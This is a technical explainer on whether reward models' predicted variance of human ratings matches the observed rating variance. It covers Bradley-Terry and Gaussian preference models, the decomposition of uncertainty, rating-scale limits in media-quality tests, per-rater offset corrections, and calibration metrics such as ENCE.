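# Calibration of a model's uncertainty about human preferences: comparing predicted and observed rating variance

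## What a preference model predicts, and what calibrated variance means

A preference model, or reward model, is trained on human judgements to score how much people will like an answer. Developers use these models to train chatbots and to pick among their answers, because people cannot score millions of answers themselves. Most preference models give each answer a single number. Some also predict the variance of people's ratings, which measures how widely the ratings spread. The predicted variance is well calibrated if it matches the variance observed when several people rate the answer.

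Suppose four people rate one answer 3, 3, 3 and 3 on a five-point scale, and rate another 1, 1, 5 and 5. Both answers have a mean of 3, but the sample variance (the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of ratings) is 0 for the first and 16/3, about 5.33, for the second. A model that outputs only the mean gives both answers a 3, so a developer looking at the scores cannot tell the answer that everyone finds acceptable from the one that half the raters like and half dislike.

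### From human judgements to a score

Preference models use human judgements in the form of ratings or comparisons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated each of two answers on a five-point scale, then chose the better one and marked whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

A model trained on ratings usually learns by regression, which minimizes the squared gap between the model's output and the rating. With unlimited data, the output settles on the average over raters, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). The average is 3 for both of the answers above.

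Comparisons are the commoner training data, and the usual way to turn them into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. In this model the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference of two scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A - r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))

A preference model is a language model with a small added layer that produces a single score once the model has processed the prompt and the whole answer. The predicted probability that one answer is preferred to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The training loss for a pair is -log sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected), which is large when the rejected answer has the higher score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same constant to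 every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, therefore shifted its scores so that the answers written by its own labellers averaged 0. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this way of building a preference model as standard, with labels from people, a prompted language model, or both.

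Developers use the finished score in two main ways. They can sample several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, or they can use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers more often, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. In both cases, raters' opinions of an answer affect the chatbot only through a single number.

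Siththaranjan et al. prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average chance that an answer beats the other answers. When raters disagree, the score an answer gets is therefore not their average opinion of it. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The minority who need the grant benefit so much from the information that its average value to users is high, but it loses most comparisons and gets a low score. The researchers call the raters' income "hidden context" because it affects the judgements but the model has no access to it.

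Developers remove much of the disagreement between annotators from the data before training. Wang and colleagues asked for three to five annotators per pair, kept the three most similar judgements and averaged them. They discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those three judgements lay more than two points apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to 0. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. This filtering makes sense if the aim is a clean signal about which answer is better, but it removes the most useful examples for training a model to predict variance.

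### What each formula can express

Developers can preserve information about disagreement by training on vote shares, the fraction of annotators who prefer one answer of a pair. If 60% prefer A, a Bradley-Terry model fits the pair with a score gap of about 0.41. But the same gap fits both a pair in which everyone finds A slightly better but chooses a little unreliably, and a pair in which 60% of people find A far better and the rest find it far worse. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the model can account for disagreement only by shrinking the gap. This is because the formula assumes that a person's liking for an answer is the answer's score plus random noise, with the same noise distribution for every answer.

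A Gaussian reward model drops that assumption. It gives each answer a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, treats a person's liking as a draw from the corresponding normal distribution, and derives the choice probability from both:

P(A over B) = Phi((r_A - r_B) / sqrt(s_A^2 + s_B^2))

Here Phi is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the means differ by 1, the formula gives 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% when both are 2.

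The two answers from the opening example show how this helps. Call the unanimous answer A and the divided one B, and add an answer C with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. The Gaussian formula gives A a 50% chance of beating B and an 84% chance of beating C, and it gives B a 65% chance of beating C. No Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all three figures. To match the two comparisons with C, A's score has to exceed B's by about 1.03, which implies that A beats B 74% of the time.

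The Gaussian model adds only spread. A normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 5.33 puts about a third of its probability between 2 and 4, where none of the four ratings of B lies. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried a categorical version, which can represent two camps because it assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced values. The unit of measurement is a more awkward problem. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the variance. Comparing that variance with the variance of ratings from 1 to 5 is meaningless until other data set the scale.

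### Variance calibration, averaged and answer by answer

The rating variance of an answer is the variance of the ratings that different people give it, and the predicted variance is the model's estimate of the rating variance. A model has variance calibration if, among answers with predicted variance v, the rating variance is v on average. If the model predicts a variance of 2 for a thousand answers, their rating variances should average 2, though some may be 0.5 and others 4.

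A stricter form requires a match on every answer. A model that meets the averaged form can still be far off on individual answers. Suppose the sample variances in the opening example, 0 and 5.33, are the true variances, and a model predicts 2.67 for both answers. The model is perfectly calibrated on average, but it is off by 2.67 on each answer. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, make the same observation about any model that predicts a constant variance, so they report how much the predictions differ from case to case alongside the calibration error.

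*Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (Jung, Lee et al., 2020) proposes an intermediate standard, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups as well as overall. For preference models, the groups could be topics or types of user. A model could then not offset understated variance on political questions by overstating it on arithmetic.

For the averaged form, Levi and colleagues compare the predicted variance with the squared distance between the observed value and the model's predicted mean. If four people rate an answer 3 and the model predicts a mean of 4 with a variance of 1, the squared distance is 1 and the prediction passes, although the raters agree completely. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) objects that this definition lets errors in the mean pass as variance, and proposes also conditioning on the predicted mean. The prediction in the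 example then fails, because answers with a predicted mean of 4 must have ratings that average 4.

Pooling the ratings of different answers also causes problems. If everybody rates one answer 1 and another 5, the correct variance is 0 for each, but the variance of all the ratings together is 4, so a perfect model would fail the test. Jung and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to require a pooled variance of v unless the answers in the pool have the same mean. Computing the variance separately for each answer and then averaging avoids this problem, but requires at least two ratings per answer.

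### Confidence in a correct label is something else

In most of machine learning, calibration refers to confidence. If a classifier is calibrated, 90% of the labels it assigns with 90% confidence are correct. This definition assumes that each case has a correct label, and when people disagree, researchers commonly treat the majority's label as correct.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows why measuring calibration against the majority label fails when people disagree. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on every item, and a classifier predicts exactly this split. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is only 60%. The usual measure compares the two and gives a calibration error of 40 percentage points, which the classifier could reduce only by predicting the wrong split.

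They confirmed this on part of ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where 100 people judged how the two sentences in each pair relate. A perfect predictor, built from the votes themselves, had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary trained language model, had a lower error, 0.14, and a standard correction of its confidence reduced that to 0.03. But the correction only reduced the average distance between RoBERTa's predictions and the human vote distribution from 0.26 to 0.22.

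A Bradley-Terry probability of 70% is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that 7 people in 10 prefer A, or that the model is 70% confident that most people prefer A. If 7 people in 10 do prefer A, the first prediction is exactly right, but the second should have been 100%. Variance calibration requires the first kind of prediction, about how people's ratings are distributed. If the ratings are 1, 1, 5 and 5, none of them is the correct one, and the model should predict their spread.

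### Noise, disagreement and ignorance

The uncertainty about a new rating has three parts. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, sets them out for an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares answers in place of people. Each rater has a settled score for an answer, the score that they would give with unlimited care, and each actual rating is that score plus random noise. Given the labels so far, the variance of a new rating from a randomly chosen rater is then a sum:

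variance of a new rating = noise within one rater + disagreement between raters + model ignorance

Noise within a rater is the variance that would appear if the same person rated the same answer many times. Disagreement between raters is the spread of the average scores that each rater would give over those repeated ratings. Model ignorance is the model's uncertainty about the average score across raters. Researchers call the sum of noise and disagreement aleatoric uncertainty, because both are part of the variation in ratings, and they call model ignorance epistemic uncertainty. Rating variance includes only the aleatoric parts.

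Repeated ratings can separate noise from disagreement only if the same people rate the same answer more than once. The ratings 1, 1, 5 and 5 could come from two people who dislike the answer and two who love it, or from four people who all waver between 1 and 5. If each of the four rates the answer again, those with firm opinions will repeat their scores and those who waver often will not. With one rating per person, only the sum of noise and disagreement is measurable.

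Ignorance, by contrast, shrinks as labels accumulate. Suppose a population splits evenly between ratings of 1 and 5, so that the rating variance is 4. (A sample of four people can easily give a different figure, such as the 5.33 in the opening example.) If the ratings are the only evidence, the variance of the estimated mean falls from 1 after four ratings to 0.01 after four hundred, while the rating variance stays at 4.

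With a single label per case, ignorance and disagreement look identical. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that gives some X-ray scans a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. All of those scans may be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. One doctor's verdict per scan produces half yes and half no in both situations. Two independent verdicts per scan distinguish the situations, because doctors will split on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a model which correctly predicts the whole mixture of such cases also gets the aleatoric part of the uncertainty right on average over all cases with the same prediction. For some measures of spread, two labels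 per case are enough to come close to this guarantee.

Treating a model's ignorance as a forecast of rating variance is therefore a mistake. A common way to estimate ignorance is to train several preference models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores differ. On a familiar kind of answer that splits people evenly between ratings of 1 and 5, all the models may predict 3, so their scores barely differ even though the rating variance is 4. On an unfamiliar kind of answer that everyone would rate 3, the scores may differ widely even though the rating variance is 0. Neither result means the ensemble has failed, because its spread should match the squared error of the predicted mean. The variance in a Gaussian reward model is different from this spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that the variance in their model does not represent uncertainty from limited data and may remain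 even with unlimited data.

### Hedging and deferring

To hedge is to choose a cautious answer, offer several readings or ask the user, because preferences are uncertain. To defer is to pass the decision, or a request for a label, to a person. Both depend on a trustworthy variance. A simple hedge subtracts one standard deviation from the mean, so the unanimous answer keeps its score of 3 and the divided one falls to about 0.7. If the model predicts a variance of 2.67 for both, each loses 1.6 points and they tie again. A model can therefore be calibrated on average and still be useless for hedging between these two answers. Requests for labels depend on ignorance instead. Lail argues that experts should label the cases where the judge is ignorant, since more labels will not make a divided group agree. If the predicted variance mixes ignorance with disagreement, experts spend time on answers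 that will stay controversial whatever they say, and may take longer to reach the answers the model gets wrong.

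## What the observed variance of human ratings contains

Researchers test a predicted variance by comparing it with the variance of several people's ratings of the same item. This observed variance depends on how much the raters disagreed about the item, how many people rated it, and how they used the scale.

Media-quality testing shows these effects clearly, because researchers in that field have long published the spread of their ratings. In a typical test, people watch a video or listen to a recording and rate its quality as 1 (bad), 2 (poor), 3 (fair), 4 (good) or 5 (excellent). The main result is each item's average rating, called the mean opinion score, but many datasets also include the variance.

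### The sampling error of a variance

The sample variance s^2 of n ratings is the sum of their squared deviations from their mean, divided by n - 1. Dividing by n would give too small a result on average, by a quarter with four raters, because the ratings lie closer to their own mean than to the population mean. Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics*, define the spread of ratings with n - 1 and warn against confusing it with the standard error of the mean, s / sqrt(n), which shrinks as the number of raters grows.

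Dividing by n - 1 removes the bias, but a single sample variance s^2 can still be far from the true variance. For roughly normal ratings, the standard deviation of s^2 is sqrt(2/(n - 1)) times the true variance, or 82% of it with four raters and 20% with fifty.

Ratings on a five-level scale are not normally distributed, and the error depends on their distribution. In general, the relative error is sqrt(2/(n - 1) + k/n), where k is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variance comes from rare, distant ratings. k is 0 for a normal distribution, -2 for an even split between two values, and about 5.1 if nine people in ten give a 4 and the tenth gives a 5.

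| Raters | Roughly normal ratings | Half give 1, half give 5 | 90% give 4, 10% give 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | 41% | 139% |
| 5 | 71% | 32% | 123% |
| 25 | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| 50 | 20% | 3% | 38% |
| 200 | 10% | 1% | 19% |

The relative error is largest for the item on which people nearly agree. Its true variance is 0.09, but the sample variance of four ratings can never equal that. About two times in three, all four raters give the same rating and the sample variance is 0. Otherwise it is at least 0.25. The evenly divided population has a true variance of 4, but its sample variance can also be 0, because one in eight groups of four raters contains only people who give a 1 or only people who give a 5.

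A study can therefore have enough raters to estimate the mean but too few to estimate the variance. In *KonVid-150k*, Götz-Hahn, Hosu and colleagues (2019) collected five ratings for each of about 150,000 videos. In a pilot study, the averages of five ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the averages of fifty other ratings, compared with 0.9 between two separate sets of fifty. Five raters thus ranked the videos almost as well as fifty, but the variance of five ratings has an error of about 71%.

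These errors largely cancel when researchers average over many answers. If a thousand answers have similar variances, researchers can estimate the average variance to within about 3% with four raters per answer. A few raters per answer are therefore enough to test variance calibration across many answers, but not to check the prediction for a single answer.

### The limits that the scale sets

The mean rating m limits how large the variance can be. For any rating x between 1 and 5, neither x - 1 nor 5 - x is negative, so their product is at least 0. Multiplied out, the product is 6x - 5 - x^2. Its average over all raters is 6m - 5 minus the average of x^2, and the average of x^2 equals the variance plus m^2. Since this average cannot be negative either,

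variance <= -m^2 + 6m - 5 = (m - 1)(5 - m)

On a scale from 1 to 5, the mean of the ratings limits how large their variance can be. The limit is 4 at a mean of 3, 1.75 at a mean of 4.5, and 0 at either end of the scale. Ratings reach it only if every rating is a 1 or a 5. For a sample variance, the limit is larger by a factor of n/(n - 1), as Pieper and Voran (2026) note in *A Mixed-Behavior Vote Model for Multimedia Subjective Quality Votes, Means, and Variances*. The ratings 1, 1, 5 and 5 therefore have a sample variance of 5.33 rather than 4.

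Whole-number ratings also have a minimum variance above zero, unless their mean is a whole number. With a mean of 4.5, the smallest possible variance is 0.25, which occurs when half the raters give a 4 and half give a 5. For any mean m that is not a whole number, the minimum is (m - l)(u - m), where l and u are the whole numbers just below and above m.

### The parabola and its flaws

Ratings in media tests rarely come near the upper limit, but their variance tends to follow its shape. According to the SOS hypothesis (SOS stands for "standard deviation of opinion scores"), the variance of every item in an experiment is roughly the same fraction of the limit:

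variance = a(-m^2 + 6m - 5)

The fraction a is 0 if the raters always agree and 1 if they use only the two ends of the scale. Nawała, Hoßfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Analysis of Experiment Precision Measures and Methods for Experiments Comparison*, fit it by least squares. They multiply each item's observed variance by its limit, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared limits. Hoßfeld and colleagues prove that a stays the same if a researcher converts the ratings to another scale, for example from 1-5 to 0-100. It may still change if the raters themselves use a different scale.

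Götz-Hahn and colleagues report a = 0.14 for KoNViD-1k and a = 0.17 for CVD2014, two earlier video datasets, and a = 0.21 for the part of their own dataset with at least 89 ratings per video. With a = 0.21, the expected variance is 0.84 at a mean of 3 and 0.37 at a mean of 4.5. They cite 0.11 to 0.21 as the recommended range for video tests and treat a value in that range as a sign of good annotation. This check makes sense for blur and compression artefacts, which attentive viewers should judge similarly, but it would work poorly for ratings of chatbot answers on contested subjects, where careful raters can disagree widely.

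The parabola is only approximate, and near the ends of the scale it can be impossible. At a mean of 4.75 the minimum variance is 0.19, but the parabola for KoNViD-1k gives 0.13. Pieper and Voran show that this happens whenever a is below 0.25. They fitted 16 speech, image and video datasets and found values from 0.145 to 0.255, with only one above 0.25. Their replacement multiplies the upper limit by a second parabola:

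variance = (m - 1)(5 - m)(w1(m - 3)^2 + w0)

In all 16 datasets the fitted w1 was positive, so the variance is flatter across the middle of the scale than the simple parabola implies. For the speech test NISQA P501, the simple parabola gives a variance of 0.58 at a mean of 3, compared with 0.52 for the new curve. At a mean of 4.5, the parabola gives 0.25 and the new curve gives 0.35.

Models of individual votes help explain these curves. Pieper and Voran (2026) propose the simplest such model in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*. In it, a rating is 1 plus the number of heads in four coin tosses, and the chance of heads rises with the item's quality. This model implies an a of exactly 0.25. In 17 of the 18 tests they examined, the observed variance was lower on average than the model's. They suggest that raters save the ends of the scale for extreme items,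 whereas the model sometimes gives a 1 or a 5 to a medium-quality item.

The mixed-behaviour model therefore combines coin tosses with other kinds of voting. To lower the variance, it adds votes that fall only on two neighbouring levels. In NISQA P501, the votes for 67 of the 240 recordings fell this way, although each recording had 18 to 32 raters. To raise the variance, the model adds votes from the widest distribution that still has a single peak. Pieper and Voran interpret a fitted value of a above 0.54 as evidence of several peaks, and warn that it may indicate a badly designed test or careless raters. For a preference model, a split between two groups of raters may be disagreement that the predicted variance should capture.

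### The mean as a baseline

The link between mean and variance makes it easy to overrate a variance prediction. A model could predict only the mean, m, and compute the variance as 0.2(m - 1)(5 - m), which gives 0.8 for answers with a mean of 3 and 0.35 for answers with a mean of 4.5. If the predicted means are accurate and the real variances follow this curve on average, the model has variance calibration in the averaged form, and its predictions correlate with the observed variances. But it predicts the same variance of 0.8 for an answer that everybody rated 3 and for one rated 1, 1, 5 and 5.

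A model has learned something about disagreement beyond the mean only if it can distinguish answers that have the same mean rating but different variances. Its variance predictions should therefore be more accurate than a baseline that estimates variance from the model's own predicted mean, using a curve fitted on training data. A parabola is the minimum baseline, and a fourth-degree curve is a stricter test.

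Researchers need to refit the curve for each dataset. *NIMA* (Talebi and Milanfar, 2017) compares several image collections. In the LIVE In the Wild database of mobile-phone photos, the spread is largest for photos of average quality, as the parabola implies. In AVA, a collection of about 255,000 photos that amateur photographers rated from 1 to 10, the spread is larger for the best and worst photos. The upper limit on variance has little influence in AVA, because the typical variance is about 2, while the limit at the overall mean of about 5.5 is 20.25.

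*MR-IQA* (2026), a paper on training models to score image quality, audits the rating variances in several datasets. The shape of the variance curve differs between datasets. Overall, variances are much larger in LIVE In the Wild and KADID-10k than in KonIQ, and much smaller in CSIQ. The paper attributes this to a mixture of disagreement, test protocol, score normalization and possibly image difficulty. A model that learns variance from several datasets at once may therefore learn to recognize the dataset. A training method that used the variances gave inconsistent results compared with a version that ignored them.

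### How well models predict the spread

NIMA is an image-scoring network that predicts the probability of each of the ten possible scores, from which the mean and standard deviation can be calculated. Talebi and Milanfar trained it to minimize the distance between the predicted and actual cumulative distributions of ratings. On AVA photos held out from training, the best version's predictions had a correlation of 0.636 with the actual means, but only 0.233 with the actual standard deviations. A straight-line fit therefore explains about 40% of the variation in the means and 5% of the variation in the standard deviations (the squares of the correlations). Sampling error probably explains little of the gap, because AVA has about 200 ratings per photo, enough to estimate a standard deviation to within roughly 5%.

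The best correlations on TID2013, a set of artificially distorted images, were higher, at 0.941 for the mean and 0.538 for the standard deviation. But observers in TID2013 compared pairs of images instead of rating each one, so the scores are counts of wins. Talebi and Milanfar's example images have standard deviations between 0.10 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 9. Such small values look more like uncertainty in the average score than a spread of opinions. The correlation of 0.538 is therefore weak evidence that the network can predict disagreement.

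More recently, researchers have predicted the spread of ratings with language models that accept images. You, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores*, trained one to complete a sentence about an image's quality with one of five words, from "bad" to "excellent". The training target divides the probability among the five words according to the mean and variance of the human ratings, so the model's probabilities give a predicted mean and variance. The researchers report that the predicted distributions closely match the human ones, but they measured the match by the distance between whole distributions, which combines errors in the mean with errors in the spread. For two normal distributions, one common measure, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard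 deviations. A model with accurate means could do well on this measure even if it gave every image the same typical standard deviation.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) compares predicted and observed variance directly, using squared error and rank correlation. It describes two ways to predict the variance. One is to train a regression model on the sample variances, and the other is to predict the probability of each rating and compute the variance from those probabilities. The regression can produce impossible values, such as a variance of 3 for an item with a mean of 4.5. A variance computed from predicted probabilities is always possible on the rating scale, and the probabilities also show whether raters split into two groups.

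A model can predict the spread of ratings without predicting their variance. *Parameterized Image Quality Score Distribution Prediction* (2022) describes ratings by 187 people per image with an alpha-stable distribution, which can be lopsided. Such a distribution has a finite variance only when it is normal, so otherwise its spread parameter can't be converted to a rating variance.

*Multivariate Probabilistic Assessment of Speech Quality* (Cumlin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) predicts a normal distribution over five aspects of a recording's quality. For each aspect, the training target is the average of five ratings, so the model learns how far that average tends to fall from its prediction. If individual ratings of a recording have a variance of 1, the average of five has a sampling variance of 0.2. The correct predicted variance is then 0.2 plus the model's squared error, and comparing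 it with the variance of individual ratings could make a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

Cumlin and colleagues say that having few raters makes it difficult to validate their predicted distributions, so they illustrate the distributions with plots. Their test recordings have between 24 and about 39 ratings each, but they report only the accuracy of the predicted means for these recordings. By contrast, *Predicting score distribution to improve non-intrusive speech quality estimation* (2022) uses the spread of individual votes in training to predict the mean better, for example by giving less weight to recordings on which the raters disagreed.

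### Raters who use the scale differently

Some of the observed variance comes from people who share an opinion but express it with different numbers. Suppose two people rank three answers in the same order, but one rates them 2, 3 and 4 and the other 3, 4 and 5. The ratings of each answer then have a sample variance of 0.5. A person's offset is the amount by which they habitually rate above or below the average rater. In a large group, if each person's offset is the same for every answer and unrelated to their opinions about particular answers, the variance of the offsets adds to the variance of every answer's ratings.

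A common remedy is to standardize each person's ratings. *MCIQA-2K* (2026), a dataset of colorized images, subtracts each rater's average from their scores and divides by their standard deviation before averaging over raters. This gives all raters the same average and spread. It can distort the data if people rated different images, because someone who saw mostly poor images ends up with the same average as someone who saw good ones.

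Statistical models of raters are an alternative. *GameScope* (2026), a dataset with an average of 37 ratings per gaming video, models each rating as the video's true quality plus the rater's offset and random noise, with more noise for inconsistent raters. The model has no term for disagreement about a particular video, so a viewer's dislike of a video that others enjoy becomes part of the noise. *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis* (2019) describes a version with an extra term for ambiguous content, which lets ratings vary more for some material than for the rest.

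Part of this apparent noise is taste. *Unifying Image Quality Assessment Datasets* (2026) estimates, for each rater, how the gap between their rating and the average depends on the image's features. These estimates explained 40.5% of the variation in the gaps, compared with 33.1% and 31.4% for two baselines. The improvement is moderate, but it means some raters consistently like certain kinds of images more than other raters do. Subtracting an offset correctly leaves this disagreement in place.

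### A per-rater correction for chatbot ratings

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied a correction of this kind to PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Raj first trained a single reward model on the pooled preferences of the participants. A straight line then converts the reward model's score r into the rating expected from one particular rater:

expected rating = slope * r + offset

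A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage (PEBS) moves each rater's slope and offset part of the way towards the population average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is T/(T + V), where T is the variance of the true slopes (or offsets) across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Raters with few ratings have a large V, so their estimates end up close to the average.

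Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters with at least six ratings each, using five-fold cross-validation, which predicts each fifth of a rater's ratings from the other four fifths. A single line for all raters gave a root mean squared error of 25.52 points. Fitting a separate line for each rater without shrinkage reduced the error to 23.73, and PEBS reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58% below the single line. When Raj fitted the lines on earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the gain was 7.55%.

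The 8.58% reduction is about 16% in squared units, so differences in how people use the scale account for perhaps a sixth of the squared error that remains on PRISM after fitting one line. The rest includes the reward model's mistakes, noise, and disagreement about particular answers. This is only an indirect guide to the rating variance, because Raj measured errors in predicting individual ratings, not the spread of several people's ratings of one answer.

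Most of the improvement came from the offsets. Correcting them alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting the slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. The offset correction helped even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information, so this part of the gain reflects how high each person tends to rate. Accuracy in predicting which of two answers a person will prefer stayed at 68.34%, because a line with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order.

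PEBS beats the single line once each rater has five ratings, but does worse with around three. Even on the full data, it made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Shrinkage also affects people with few ratings the most, and if many of them belong to an under-represented group, it can hide a real difference between that group and the majority. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when decisions depend on unusual opinions.

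### When to remove the differences

Whether to remove offsets depends on how the variance will be used. When a developer is choosing among answers to the same prompt, a rater's constant offset raises or lowers all the ratings equally, so it doesn't help identify the best answer. Leaving offsets in also weakens a hedge that penalizes disagreement by subtracting one standard deviation from each answer's score. Suppose that disagreement contributes 0.2 to the variance of one answer and 1 to that of another. The penalties are then 0.45 and 1 points, a difference of 0.55. If offsets add 0.5 to both variances, the penalties rise to 0.84 and 1.22, and the difference shrinks to 0.39 even though people disagree about the answers as much as before.

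If the developer wants to know how many users will rate an answer below 3, the offsets belong in the variance, because harsh raters will give those scores. Researchers must also keep the offsets in both the predicted and observed variance or remove them from both. If they compare the predictions of a model trained on raw ratings with ratings from which they have removed the offsets, the model will seem to overstate the variance.

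A person who gives every chatbot answer a low score may dislike chatbots rather than have a habit of scoring low. Items on which almost everyone agrees can help separate the two. Götz-Hahn and colleagues included excellent and badly degraded videos in their test to catch careless raters, and developers could similarly include plainly good and plainly useless answers. If a person rates even the plainly good answers low, the cause is probably how they use the scale. If they give low ratings only to answers about politics, those ratings reflect an opinion, and removing them would erase real disagreement.

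Slopes are harder to interpret, because someone with a steep slope may like to use the whole scale or may care more than others about the qualities that the reward model scores. *MCIQA-2K* divides each person's ratings by their standard deviation, which removes both kinds of difference. Raj found that the variation in slopes on PRISM came mainly from differences in raters' values, not from noise in their ratings. Correcting only the offset keeps the differences in slope and still captures most of the gain on PRISM.

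No correction fully undoes the effect of a bounded scale. Suppose a generous rater usually scores one point above the others. This rater gives a 5 to an answer that the others rate 4, but also to an answer that the others rate 5, because the scale ends at 5. Subtracting one point turns both ratings into 4, which brings the rater into agreement with the others on the first answer but creates a disagreement on the second.

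## How predicted and observed variance are compared

The simplest test of predicted variances compares the mean predicted variance with the mean sample variance of the ratings, using answers that the model did not see in training. The model is miscalibrated if the two means differ, but they may also agree when it understates the spread on half of the answers and overstates it on the other half. Researchers therefore compare the means within groups of answers with similar predicted variances.

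### The binned comparison

A binned comparison requires at least two ratings per answer. The researcher sorts the answers by predicted variance, divides them into groups of equal size (bins), and computes the mean predicted and observed variance in each bin. If the model is calibrated, the two means are about equal in every bin, so a plot of one against the other (a reliability diagram) follows the diagonal.

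Suppose a model gives these results in three bins:

| Bin | Predicted variance | Observed variance | Predicted standard deviation | Observed standard deviation | Gap relative to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Middle | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| High | 1.44 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The model ranks the bins correctly by variance, and its average predicted variance of 0.78 nearly matches the observed 0.77. But it predicts only half the observed variance in the low bin, where people mostly agree, and 44% too much in the high bin, where they disagree most. Subtracting one predicted standard deviation as a hedge would lower scores in the high bin by 0.7 points more than scores in the low bin. With the observed standard deviations, the difference would be only 0.29 points.

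The standard deviations in the table are square roots of the mean variances. Averaging the standard deviations of individual answers would bias the comparison, because the sample standard deviation of four roughly normal ratings is 8% too small on average, even though the sample variance is right on average.

Items also need to be binned by predicted variance rather than observed variance. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, which predicts how much people disagree about whether a text is offensive, hateful or toxic, groups its texts by observed variance. The predictions rise with the observed variance, but they cluster in the middle of the range and rarely come near 0. A perfect model would show the same pattern if there were few raters. Suppose the true variances average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each item gets roughly normal ratings from four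 people. Sampling error then produces many of the extreme observed variances. In a straight-line fit, items whose observed variance is 1 above the average have a true variance only 0.23 above it. A plot grouped by observed variance therefore cannot show whether a model's predictions vary too little.

### ENCE and the variance of z-scores

Researchers often reduce the reliability diagram to one number, the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), which Levi and colleagues proposed. It is the average of the relative gaps in the last column of the table:

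ENCE = average over bins of |predicted standard deviation - observed standard deviation| / predicted standard deviation

In the example, it is (0.41 + 0.12 + 0.17) / 3, or about 0.23. The bins' standard deviations are therefore off by about 23% on average, even though the bins are in the right order and the overall average is nearly perfect. The formula takes absolute values, so it does not show the direction of the errors. The diagram is still needed to see that the model exaggerates the differences between answers.

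ENCE divides by the predicted variance, so it gives much weight to bins where that variance is low. In the example, the low bin contributes 59% of the total. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative, the uncertainty calibration error, which averages the absolute gaps between the predicted and observed variances. It is 0.28 in the example, and the high bin contributes more than half of it. ENCE is more useful to a developer who mainly needs to recognize answers that nearly everyone accepts.

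Another approach computes a z-score for each rating by dividing its difference from the predicted mean by the predicted standard deviation. If the predicted means and variances are right, the z-scores have a variance of 1. When the predicted means are correct, the variance of the z-scores in each bin of the example is roughly the observed variance divided by the predicted one: 2.0, 1.25 and 0.69. These average 1.31, so this test detects a problem even without bins, whereas the overall mean variances differed by only about 1%. In *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, Pernot (2023) prefers z-scores because they keep each prediction paired with its own error.

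Pernot also defines a summary over bins, the z-variance error (ZVE). It averages the absolute value of the logarithm of each bin's z-score variance, then takes the exponential of the result. A calibrated model scores 1. The example scores 1.53, so the predicted variance in a typical bin is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. When predicted variances are close to 0, a few answers can dominate a bin's z-score variance. For example, if a model predicts a variance of 0.01 and four people give ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 5, the observed variance is 25 times the prediction.

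### How many bins

No single ENCE value indicates calibration. Even when predictions are perfectly calibrated, chance moves the observed variance in each bin a little above or below the prediction, and these deviations don't cancel because ENCE uses their absolute values. With more bins, each bin has fewer answers, so the deviations are larger. Pernot found that the ENCE of calibrated predictions grows with the square root of the number of bins. In a simulation with 5,000 perfectly calibrated predictions, 36 bins gave an ENCE of 5%.

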